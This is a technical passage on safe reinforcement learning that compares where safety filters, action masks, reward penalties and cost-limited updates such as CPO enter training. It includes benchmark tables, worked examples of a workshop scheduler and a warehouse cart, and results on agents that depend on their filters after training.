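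For some algorithms, even the individual updates are the same in both designs. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, computes its advantages from the rewards and a critic $V(s)$ that evaluates states, so the calculation does not use the action. The rewards, states and log-probability of the proposal are the same in both designs. If training starts from the same weights and uses the same random numbers, every update is therefore identical. PPO computes its advantages in the same way, but the paper's proof does not cover its clipped objective.

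Algorithms with a critic for actions, such as the off-policy algorithm TD3, lack this property. With these algorithms, the two designs can converge to different policies even though their best possible returns are equal.

### Action aliasing

An example task has one state, and each action is a single number. Actions up to 1 are allowed, and the reward is $-(\tilde{a} - 0.6)^2$, so the best action is 0.6. A filter projects any action above 1 to 1.

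| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Slope of the reward | Slope with penalty $0.5(a-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.16 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.16 | 0 | −2 |

At 0.8 the slope is −0.4, so lowering the proposal raises the reward, and the update moves the action towards 0.6. Because of action aliasing, the proposals 1.5, 2 and 3 all give a reward of −0.16, so the slope at 2 is zero and a deterministic policy that starts there stops learning.

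If the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic assigns −0.16 to every proposal above 1, so $\nabla_a Q_{\text{env}}$ is zero there. If the filter is in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action, 1, where its slope of $-2(1 - 0.6) = -0.8$ points towards the best action. But a small change to the proposal, 2, still leaves the executed action at 1, so the filter's Jacobian is zero, and so is its product with the critic's slope.

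With several action dimensions, projection removes only part of the gradient. Suppose a robot proposes 3 m/s towards a wall and 2 m/s along it, and the filter reduces the first speed to 1 m/s. The Jacobian is

$$\nabla_a F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The update can still improve the speed along the wall but receives no information about the speed towards it. In a corner, two constraints are active and both diagonal entries are zero, so the update receives no information about either speed.

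Aliasing does more harm when the filter is in the policy, because the zero in the Jacobian is exact and permanent. A learned critic is only approximately flat, and its errors can leave a slope that may help the agent return to the allowed set.

Randomness also helps if the policy is close to the edge. With a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31 per cent of proposals fall below 1 and earn different rewards, so the agent can learn that lower is better. With a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, practically none fall below 1.

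### Restoring the slope

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is an override penalty that grows with the correction. In the example, subtracting $0.5(a - 1)^2$ gives a slope of −1 at $a = 2$ and leaves rewards for allowed actions unchanged. The slope shrinks as the proposal approaches 1, so exact gradient steps would move the proposal closer to 1 but never below it. In practice, random exploration or a critic that smooths over the boundary can push the proposal below 1, and the task reward then leads it to 0.6.

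The same penalty in the reward does not solve the problem if the filter is in the policy, because the gradient still has to pass through the filter's Jacobian. The paper compares two ways around this:

- A direct loss subtracts $w\|a - \tilde{a}\|^2$ from the policy's objective. It acts on the proposal without passing through the filter, but it accounts only for the current correction and can push a proposal no further than the edge.
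- A penalty critic is a second critic that learns the sum of present and future override penalties for each proposal. It can therefore steer the agent away from an action that will cause overrides later, and can move proposals into the interior of the allowed set.

The penalty critic, which the paper introduces, adds a second term to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\, \nabla_a F\, \nabla_{\tilde{a}} Q_{\text{pol}}(s, \tilde{a})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\, \nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}(s, a)\right].$$

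In the example with $w = 0.5$, the first term is still zero at $a = 2$, but the second term has a slope of −1.

The researchers tested all versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, navigating past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights from 0.1 to 2. The table shows TD3's average test returns after training, with the best weight for each modified version. Higher returns are better, so −7.5 is better than −11.5.

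| Task | Filter in environment | With override penalty | Filter in policy | With direct loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. Each remedy improved it on every task. Which remedy worked better depended on where the best action lies. In navigation, an obstacle always stands between start and goal, so the best safe action is usually at the edge of the allowed set, and the direct loss works well. On the other tasks, the best action is often in the interior, which only the penalty critic can reach.

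The override penalty had mixed results for TD3. On the building task, a weight of 1 cut overrides from about 17 per test episode to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 reduced the return to −45.5. An agent can learn to avoid the filter by giving up performance, and the override rate alone would not show this.

For A2C, the unmodified designs gave identical results, as expected from the proof, with an average return of −177 on the pendulum. A suitable override penalty raised it to −25. Aliasing can therefore also severely limit a learner's performance when its updates are the same in both designs.

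These comparisons favour the modified versions somewhat, because the weight for each was chosen from four options. The returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 in navigation. Even so, in the statistical tests for every task, at least one modified version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment with a penalty.

Training TD3 with the filter in the policy improved the return but took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, mainly because the program had to differentiate the filter's optimisation problem. Adding an override penalty to the environment took no extra time. The paper therefore treats the unmodified filter in the environment as a strong starting point, especially where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find, and reserves the slower design for tasks where the higher return justifies the extra computing time.

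### Putting a cost limit into the update

Everything so far in this section relies on a filter to enforce the rule. If nobody can build one, the update itself can keep the expected cost $J_C$ within a limit $d$. A task with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Lagrangian methods approach the limit gradually by adjusting a penalty weight. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) instead requires every update to satisfy the limit, at least approximately.

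Their method, CPO, extends TRPO, an older on-policy algorithm. TRPO allows only small policy changes, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. The trust region is the set of policies within a chosen divergence $\delta$ of the current one. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, the mean can move by up to about 0.14.

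Within this region, CPO approximates the reward and the cost by straight lines. If $x$ is the change in the network's weights, the update solves

$$\max_x\ g^T x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C - d + b^T x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^T H x \le \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, and the matrix $H$ converts a change of weights into a divergence between policies.

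For example, take a policy with two weights, $g = (3, 4)$, $b = (0, 10)$ and a cost limit of 25. For simplicity, let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so the step can have length at most 1. Without a cost limit, the best step would be (0.6, 0.8), which raises the predicted reward by 5 and the predicted cost by 8.

| Current cost | CPO's step | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
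|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | (0.98, 0.20) | 25 | +3.7 |
| 30 | (0.87, −0.50) | 25 | +0.6 |
| 40 | (0, −1) | 30 | −4 |

At a cost of 23, CPO shortens the part of the step that raises the cost and uses the rest of the trust region for reward. At 30, it can still return to the limit in one step. At 40, no step inside the trust region reaches the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost regardless of the effect on reward.

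After calculating a step, CPO checks it against the collected data and shortens it until the estimated cost and the divergence from the old policy are acceptable. Unlike a Lagrangian method, CPO recalculates the constraint's weight at each update, so it does not carry over a weight that has become too high or too low.

Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle within a narrow safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. With a four-legged robot, for instance, the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, and then the cost jumped. On the same task, results with a fixed penalty were very sensitive to its size. A penalty of 1 led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward.

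### Why CPO can still exceed the limit

CPO predicts the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. If the update makes a robot turn into a corridor it rarely entered before, the data say little about the cost there. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. Even if the program solves each update exactly,

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

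where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the last term is 140, so a limit of 25 guarantees only a discounted cost of at most 165. The actual excess is usually much smaller, but the bound does not ensure that.

The program also uses linear approximations and gradients estimated from a limited sample, which add errors that the bound doesn't cover. A stricter version of the update would guarantee that the policy stays within the limit at every step, but would allow only very small steps when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

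Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin. A learned model predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and the program counted this probability as an extra cost. In their tests, the margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors. It also gave the agent a signal before a violation.

Like a Lagrangian method, CPO provides a soft constraint, because even a perfect version would limit only the average cost and leave the agent free to try any action.

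### Later constrained updates

Much of the later work tries to simplify the update or bring the policy back within the constraint limit more reliably. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step that improves the reward, then projects the resulting policy back to the constraint. The projection changes the policy's weights, not an action, and avoids updates for which CPO's problem has no solution. The distance measure that worked better for the projection varied by task.

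According to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), updates like CPO's are hard to scale to more difficult tasks and larger networks because they rely on TRPO, which is sample-inefficient. One alternative, P3O, replaces the constraint with a penalty in a PPO-style objective. Another, C-TRPO, changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies so that the trust region contains only policies that meet the cost limit.

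A more recent method works with ordinary gradient steps and corrects a Lagrangian weight's slow response. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a term to the weight whenever the cost is above the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda + f\,\frac{\max(0,\ J_C - d)}{\|b\|^2}.$$

Here $b$ is again the gradient of the cost, and $f$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction is meant to remove. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit. If the cost changes slowly with the weights and $\|b\| = 5$, the policy has to move a distance of $10/5 = 2$ to remove the excess. If it changes quickly and $\|b\| = 20$, a distance of 0.5 is enough. Dividing by $\|b\|^2$ accounts for this difference, which keeps the policy from returning too slowly in the first case or overshooting in the second. Below the limit the term is zero, and the best policy stays the same.

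Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. The table gives return, then cost, near the end of training for five of the tasks.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO with Lagrangian weight | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
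| Hopping robot, speed limit | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| Car, driving to goals | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Simple robot, moving to goals | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO ended above the limit on four of these five tasks, and C-TRPO on two despite its safer trust region. CSPO stayed below the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always have the highest return. On a task with a running two-legged robot, its return was 2,008, while C-TRPO's was 2,749 at about the same cost.

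These are averages from the end of training, and CSPO still exceeded the limit at times before then. With the four-legged robot, it took an average of 3.6 training epochs to return to the limit when the cost changed slowly with the weights, and 5.3 when the cost changed quickly. The method also depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when violations are rare. The choice of $f$ matters too, and Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

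CPO's basic step is still used with other kinds of limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it, and *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with one based on a quantile. A quantile limit can address the rare, very high-cost episodes that an average hides. For example, a 95 per cent quantile of 25 means that at most one episode in 20 has a cost above 25.

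A builder can also combine a constrained update with a filter, using the update to limit costs that matter on average and the filter to block actions that must never happen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter, and says that physical systems often still need safeguards during training and in use.

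## Choosing among the integration points

Most experiments compare an agent guided at one integration point with an unguided agent. To choose between points, a builder needs tests that change only the point and keep the task and learning algorithm the same. Few such tests exist, and no single point performs best in all of them.

### Spieker's card game and grid world

Spieker trained four PPO agents on the card game for 50 million frames. One had no guidance, and the other three had an observation mask, a filter and an action mask, respectively. Each agent played 64 games in parallel, and the results combine ten training runs.

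The agent with the action mask earned the most from the start and levelled off sooner than the others. The agent with the filter came second and the one with the observation mask third. The observation-mask agent was unstable for a stretch near the end of training but still beat the agent without guidance.

In the grid world, where the agent has to collect different items and avoid duplicates, it can walk forward, turn left, turn right or pick up an item, and it observes a field of 7 by 7 tiles. Each new item earns 1/16, and reaching the exit earns

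$$1 - 0.8 \cdot \frac{\text{steps}}{8192},$$

which is at least 0.2. The unguided agent's average reward stayed close to that minimum, and it showed no sign of learning to collect different items. All three guided agents did better. This time the observation mask came first, the action mask second and the filter third.

The order changed because the two rules concern different things. In the card game, the action mask can remove exactly the illegal card-pile pairings, but there is rarely a card for the observation mask to hide.

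In the grid world, the agent sees the object that the rule concerns several steps before reaching it. The action mask does nothing until the agent is standing in front of a duplicate, by which time it may have crossed half a room. The observation mask makes the duplicate look like a wall as soon as it comes into view, so the agent has no reason to approach it. The agent with the action mask still improved faster early on, before the agent with the observation mask had learned to avoid walls.

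The two tasks suggest that guidance works best at a point where the constraint model can express the whole rule, and early enough to affect the decisions that lead to a violation. They do not fully isolate the effect of the integration point, because the three constraint models also gave the agent different amounts of help. The card-game filter chose the legal move with the smallest gap, which is a playing strategy as well as a correction. The grid-world action mask forced the agent to pick up any new item in front of it, while the filter turned the agent to the right.

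Spieker reports results only as curves of average and best reward across the 64 environments. The curves show how the agents rank, but not their final scores or a separate count of violations. The missing count matters in the grid world because the best-scoring agent there was also the only guided agent that could still collect a duplicate.

### A benchmark with one safe region for all methods

Krasowski and colleagues kept the constraint model fixed by computing one recoverable region for each task and giving it to every method, so that differences in the results came from how each method used the region. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They used DQN, TD3, SAC, PPO with discrete actions, and PPO with continuous actions, with ten training runs for each.

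None of the guided agents broke the rule. The methods differed less clearly on the pendulum, so the comparison is based mainly on the quadrotor. The table shows rewards and override rates in test episodes after training, for agents trained without an override penalty. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Overrides | Projection | Overrides | Action mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
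| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 with 5 per cent overrides, and projection scored −0.20 with 52 per cent. Over all five algorithms, replacement averaged −0.18 and projection −0.24. The mask was best with TD3 but worst with DQN and continuous PPO. The gaps between methods are often no larger than the variation in the results. For instance, replacement led the mask by 0.12 with discrete PPO, where the standard deviations were 0.16 and 0.14.

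Krasowski and colleagues give two reasons for projection's weak results. First, projection moves the system towards the edge of the recoverable region, where few safe actions are left at the next step, so several bad proposals in a row can leave the agent almost no choice. A random safe action usually lies further inside the allowed set. Second, small numerical errors sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable.

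They also conclude that replacement relied less on the safety mechanism than masking did, but this comparison is weak because it uses two different measures. They counted the steps with an override for the filters, but for the mask they compared the average size of the allowed set with its size at the target point.

A constant override penalty gave the best results overall, raising the average reward from −0.18 to −0.16 for random replacement and from −0.24 to −0.21 for projection. With projection, its effect on overrides depended on the type of action. Overrides fell from 46 to 2 per cent for discrete PPO, but only from 47 to 44 per cent for continuous PPO, and they stayed at 26 per cent for TD3. Action aliasing is a likely reason, since a constant penalty does not remove it.

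The unguided agents' results depended heavily on the algorithm. With continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC, they scored between −0.86 and −0.90 in the tests and had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent. With discrete PPO, the unguided agent scored −0.11, better than any of the three guided versions in the table, and had no violations in the tests, although it had been free to break the rule throughout training.

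These results come from two small balancing tasks and may not hold for others. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six, and neither task has moving obstacles or rules about the order of events. The target also lies well inside the safe region, so an action that restores safety usually helps with the task too, which favours replacement. The continuous mask was the simple rescaling to a centred box rather than one of the later masks by Stolz and colleagues.

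Earlier studies that Krasowski and colleagues cite also had mixed results. Brosowsky and colleagues found that an agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection when a car had to keep its distance from the one in front. Wang found that an agent reached the goal less often with a discrete mask than with continuous projection, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

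### What newer comparisons add

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares filters with a reward penalty and a Lagrangian update, using SAC on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a target and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives the return and then the number of violations, averaged over five training runs.

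| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| Fail-safe replacement | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Projection | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| Reward penalty | 475 / 19 | −196 / 20 | 0.1 / 8,391 | 409 / 2,082 |
| Lagrangian update | 475 / 99 | −193 / 24 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
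| Blended controller | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

Fail-safe replacement had far fewer violations than either soft method on every task. Oh and colleagues also found that filtered agents broke the rule less often than agents trained with CPO. But the soft methods got clearly higher returns on the cart task, where replacement's return varied widely between runs.

The projection results are weak evidence about projection in general, because the filter used the raw limits on position, angle and so on as its barriers, and its optimization problem often had no solution near those limits. A system with momentum needs barriers based on the recoverable region, the set of states from which it can still be kept within the limits. Replacement used such a region, but Cao and colleagues computed it from a linear model, which probably explains the 50 violations on the quadrotor.

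The last row is their own method. It mixes the agent's action $a$ with the fallback's action $a_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\tilde{a} = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0 deep inside the safe region and 1 at its edge, where the fallback takes over completely. The agent learns how sharply the weight rises in between. Mixing also reduces random exploration near the edge. A weight of 0.5, for example, halves the spread of the agent's actions. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, changing the agent's proposed action changes the executed action, so the policy update still has a direction.

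In a further test on the cart, plain replacement failed when the fallback and the task had different targets. The fallback always steered the cart to position 0, while the task's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m away. At 0.1 and 0.2 m, the override rate under replacement stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, the critic's error rose sharply and learning stalled. The blended controller kept improving at all three distances. Krasowski and colleagues' ranking may therefore hold only where the fallback also moves the system toward the task's goal.

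Another recent result conflicts with the one from Spieker's card game. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) trained models to add geometric constraints to engineering drawings, and masking invalid actions made learning worse with every reinforcement-learning algorithm tried. The paper's theory is that the mask restricted exploration too much and deprived the agent of useful negative feedback. In most published cases, masks help. Zabounidis and colleagues call them standard practice in strategy games, combinatorial optimisation and robotics, and show how valid actions can disappear from an unmasked policy. Still, the CAD result is a reason to run a short comparison of training with and without a mask before relying on one.

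### The points side by side

The table separates replacement filters from projection filters because they affect learning differently. "Hard" reliability depends on the constraint model being correct and the agent starting inside the recoverable region.

| Integration point | Exploration freedom | Reliability | Sample efficiency | Access needed | Computing cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
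| Observation | Every action remains possible | No guarantee | High if the rule concerns things observed in advance, otherwise a small gain | Inputs | One pass over the observation per step | Curves by Spieker for efficiency; the rest follows from the design |
| Filter with replacement | All verified actions, but a fail-safe repeats one manoeuvre | Hard | Good early on; can stall if the fallback opposes the task | Outputs | One check with a fail-safe; up to one per action with random replacement | Tests by Krasowski and colleagues and Cao and colleagues |
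| Filter with projection | All verified actions, with too much practice at the edge | Hard while the problem has a solution | Mixed; better with a suitable override penalty | Outputs | Usually an optimisation per step | The same two tests, and drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues |
| Action mask | All verified actions, in the policy's own proportions if discrete | Hard while an action is left | Large gain with many invalid discrete actions; mixed for continuous ones | Action probabilities | One check per discrete action; an allowed set to compute if continuous | Huang and Ontañón, Spieker and Krasowski and colleagues; the drawing task is a counterexample |
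| Reward | Every action remains possible | Soft | Often low with many invalid actions | Reward signal | Very low if a violation is easy to detect | Huang and Ontañón; Cao and colleagues |
| Update with a cost limit | Every action remains possible | Soft, and usually only on average | Often lower than with a filter | Training code | Cost estimates, and more for CPO's constrained step | Oh and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Belouadah and colleagues |

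The entries on freedom, reliability and access mostly follow from how each method works, so they should carry over to new tasks. The sample efficiency column is the least certain because it comes from a few simulated tasks, and the ranking of the methods changed between them.

Computing time depends on the implementation. In one timing run by Cao and colleagues, choosing an action took 8.0 to 8.9 ms with projection and 2.3 to 4.4 ms without guidance. Replacement took only 0.3 to 2.9 ms because the fallback, a single matrix multiplication, was quicker than the neural network. A fallback that simulates 100 steps would be slower than the network.

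### Five questions in order

The early questions rule out whole groups of methods, and the later ones choose among those that remain.

1. Is a single violation tolerable? If not, a reward penalty or a cost limit cannot be the only protection. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves a related point for a single decision. If the values of all actions lie between 0 and 10, subtracting more than 10 from every forbidden action ensures a permitted choice. If the values have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is large enough. The builder should answer this question separately for training and for use, because a crash in a simulator usually costs only time.

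2. Is there a trustworthy model of the dynamics? A rule about the current move, as in the card game, does not need one. A rule about future states does, and the sensors must also measure the state to within known error bounds. Without both, no integration point gives a hard guarantee. If a violation is also intolerable, the agent should not train on the real system. Where violations are tolerable, a penalty or a cost limit needs no model.

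3. Are the actions discrete? If they are, and checking each one is affordable, an action mask is the natural first choice. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues recommend fail-safe replacement with an override penalty as a simple method that performed well. They would use projection mainly where a barrier function or predictive controller already exists. If the fallback works against the task, projection deserves a test even so, because it changes the agent's action less.

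4. Can the builder change the agent's internals? A closed product rules out a mask or a cost limit. That leaves the observation, the outgoing action and, if the product still learns, the reward. A finished agent that no longer learns cannot respond to a penalty at all.

5. Will the guidance be present in use? If it will, the agent does not have to learn the rule itself, and a mask or filter can go on enforcing it. If it will not, the agent needs a reason to avoid forbidden actions unaided, such as a penalty, and it must not depend on an altered observation that will no longer be available.

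### Which combinations make sense

Two integration points complement each other when one does something the other cannot. A filter protects the system but gives the agent no signal that its proposal was bad, so adding a penalty for overrides provides that signal. Similarly, a fail-safe controller can take over when the optimisation used for projection has no solution.

The observation and the reward also work together. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, includes the list of allowed moves in the state. A move outside the list incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The model can therefore learn to follow the list, but it can still choose other moves. The best policy avoids them entirely only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

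Other combinations are redundant. Stappert and colleagues point out that a mask for invalid actions removes the need to penalise them, since the agent can no longer choose them. They instead combined this mask with masks that enforce rules of thumb, such as retrieving a car from storage whenever possible.

Some combinations of integration points can cause problems. If an observation mask hides an obstacle and a filter keeps the agent away from it, the agent's actions fail for reasons it can't observe. The observation should therefore include whatever determines the filter's decisions. The filter must also use the true state and act last, because a later component could otherwise turn an approved action into a forbidden one.

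### Case one: assigning jobs in a workshop

In this invented case, an agent assigns 12 waiting jobs to 5 machines. Its 61 actions are the 60 possible job-machine pairings and the option to wait. Each machine can process only certain jobs, and only while it is free, so 6 pairings are allowed at a typical moment. A wrong assignment in the real workshop can ruin an expensive tool, but the agent trains in a simulator.

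Violations are tolerable during training but not in use, so the final system needs a hard guarantee against them. Checking the rule requires only a correct list of what each machine can process and a reliable signal that it is free, not a model of the dynamics. Waiting is always allowed, so every state has a legal action. The actions are discrete, the team has its own PPO code, and the check will also run in the workshop.

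The choice is an action mask. It requires 61 quick checks per step, but it stops an untrained agent from wasting most of its attempts. Without the mask, the agent would choose an allowed action only 7 times in 61. With the mask in place, a penalty for invalid assignments would add nothing. An observation mask that hid jobs with no free machine could do harm, because the agent needs to plan for those jobs.

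If the agent were a closed product that still learned, the team would need a filter. If the filter replaced each blocked assignment with waiting, an untrained agent would wait on about 90 per cent of steps and learn little about the machines. Substituting a random allowed assignment would give it more varied experience at first, and penalising overrides would encourage it to propose allowed assignments itself.

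### Case two: a cart among pedestrians

The second case, also invented, is a warehouse cart that learns partly on the real floor. It chooses its speed, up to 2 m/s, and must never be moving when it touches a person. It should also spend no more than 60 seconds per shift in a narrow aisle that staff use, though a few seconds over is acceptable. The team controls the training code, and all the guidance will remain in use.

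Contact while moving is intolerable, so the rule against it needs a filter. The aisle limit can be a soft constraint because breaking it is tolerable.

For the filter, suppose the cart brakes at 2 m/s², people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, and sensing and control take 0.2 s in total. In the worst case, a person walks straight towards the cart until it stops. At speed $v$, the cart therefore needs a distance of

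$$\frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 2} + 1.5 \cdot \frac{v}{2} + 0.2\,(v + 1.5).$$

The terms are the braking distance, the distance the person walks while the cart brakes, and the distance the cart and the person close during the delay. At 2 m/s they add up to $1 + 1.5 + 0.7 = 3.2$ m. If the nearest person is 2 m away, the highest safe speed is about 1.3 m/s.

Because speed is continuous, the remaining options are replacement and projection. Full braking is a safe replacement, but it interferes with delivering goods, much as the fallback on Cao and colleagues' cart interfered with reaching a distant target. Projection reduces a proposed 2 m/s to 1.3 m/s, so the delivery cart keeps moving. With a single speed limit, projection needs only a formula, not a solver. The cart still brakes fully if there is a sensor fault or a person appears closer than the model allows.

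The team adds an override penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so the agent learns to slow down by itself. For the aisle, the team adds the remaining seconds to the observation and replaces the normal reward with a penalty once time runs out.

The finished design uses three integration points: a filter for contact, an extra input for the aisle budget, and the reward for both rules. The team should log contacts, overrides and aisle time separately, because the combined reward could rise while any one of them got worse. The team should also measure the braking rate and the delay with a full load before the first run on the real floor. If the loaded cart brakes at only 1.5 m/s², it needs about 4.0 m at 2 m/s, which is more than the filter's 3.2 m.

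## Adding or removing the guidance after training

Sometimes an agent has to work without the filter or mask it trained with. A robot's computer may be too slow to run the filter, or the constraint check may need information that only the simulator has. In other cases, a team adds a filter to an agent that trained without one. Either way, the agent now controls a system it never trained on.

| In training | In use | Main risk |
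|---|---|---|
| Guided | Guided | The agent relies on the guidance, so a fault in it is serious |
| Guided | Unguided | The agent never learned the rule |
| Unguided | Guided | Corrections interrupt behaviour that the agent learned without them |
| Unguided | Unguided | Nothing prevents violations at any time |

The theorem by Oh and colleagues that filtering need not lower the final return assumes that the filter stays in place, so it covers only the first row. Unlike a filter or mask, a reward penalty can act only during training, but its effect remains in the network's weights, so it can still influence an agent that runs without guidance.

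### Removing a filter

Yang and colleagues trained four policies to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal. They trained one with a barrier filter, one with a barrier-inspired reward term, one with both and one with neither. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
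| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The two filtered policies did equally well with the filter on. Testing them without it showed that only one had learned to avoid obstacles by itself.

The filter-only policy even did worse than the policy with no guidance. For each crash during training, the unguided policy lost 1 point and the reward for any further progress. When the filter-only policy steered towards an obstacle, the filter turned the robot aside and the robot went on earning reward for approaching the goal, so training gave the policy no incentive to avoid crashes itself.

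The barrier-inspired term penalizes such proposals. It has a weight of 100, while progress earns at most about 20 per step, so the penalty for a proposal that needs a large correction far exceeds the reward for progress.

Without the filter, the policy trained with both parts succeeded in only eight more environments than the reward-only policy, which could easily be due to chance. The reward term therefore accounts for most of the success without a filter. The filter mainly helped during training, when both policies that used it learned faster and avoided violations. It may also have made the policy more robust. When the robot's velocity was randomly disturbed, success without the filter was 91.7 per cent for the policy trained with both parts and 87.6 per cent for the reward-only policy. But even the best policy failed in about one environment in 14 when run without the filter, which is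 too often for a rule that the robot must never break.

Yang and colleagues also trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them, even when the commanded velocity led straight into one. On stairs, it had no view of the terrain and relied on sensing its own movements. It climbed wooden steps 0.14 m high, outdoor concrete steps of similar height and indoor steps 0.3 m high. With a controller trained without the barrier method, the robot caught its foot on the 0.3 m steps and stumbled.

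The robot tests show that a controller can work on real hardware after its filter is removed, but the paper gives no success rates for them. The stair controller also had a modified reward for lifting its feet and a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier method may not explain the whole difference.

### When an agent becomes dependent

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and tested them with and without a filter. They call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly without the filter. In their main task, a spacecraft has to dock with another at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. The table shows average success rates for PPO agents with one of the filters.

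| Docking task | Override penalty | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On a simpler pendulum task, the agents did equally well with and without the filter. Dependence on the filter also varied between training runs that differed only in random seed, so a single run cannot show whether a design is prone to it. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

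Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later varied the penalty's size in their drone simulation, where the highest possible return was 250.

| Weight of override penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

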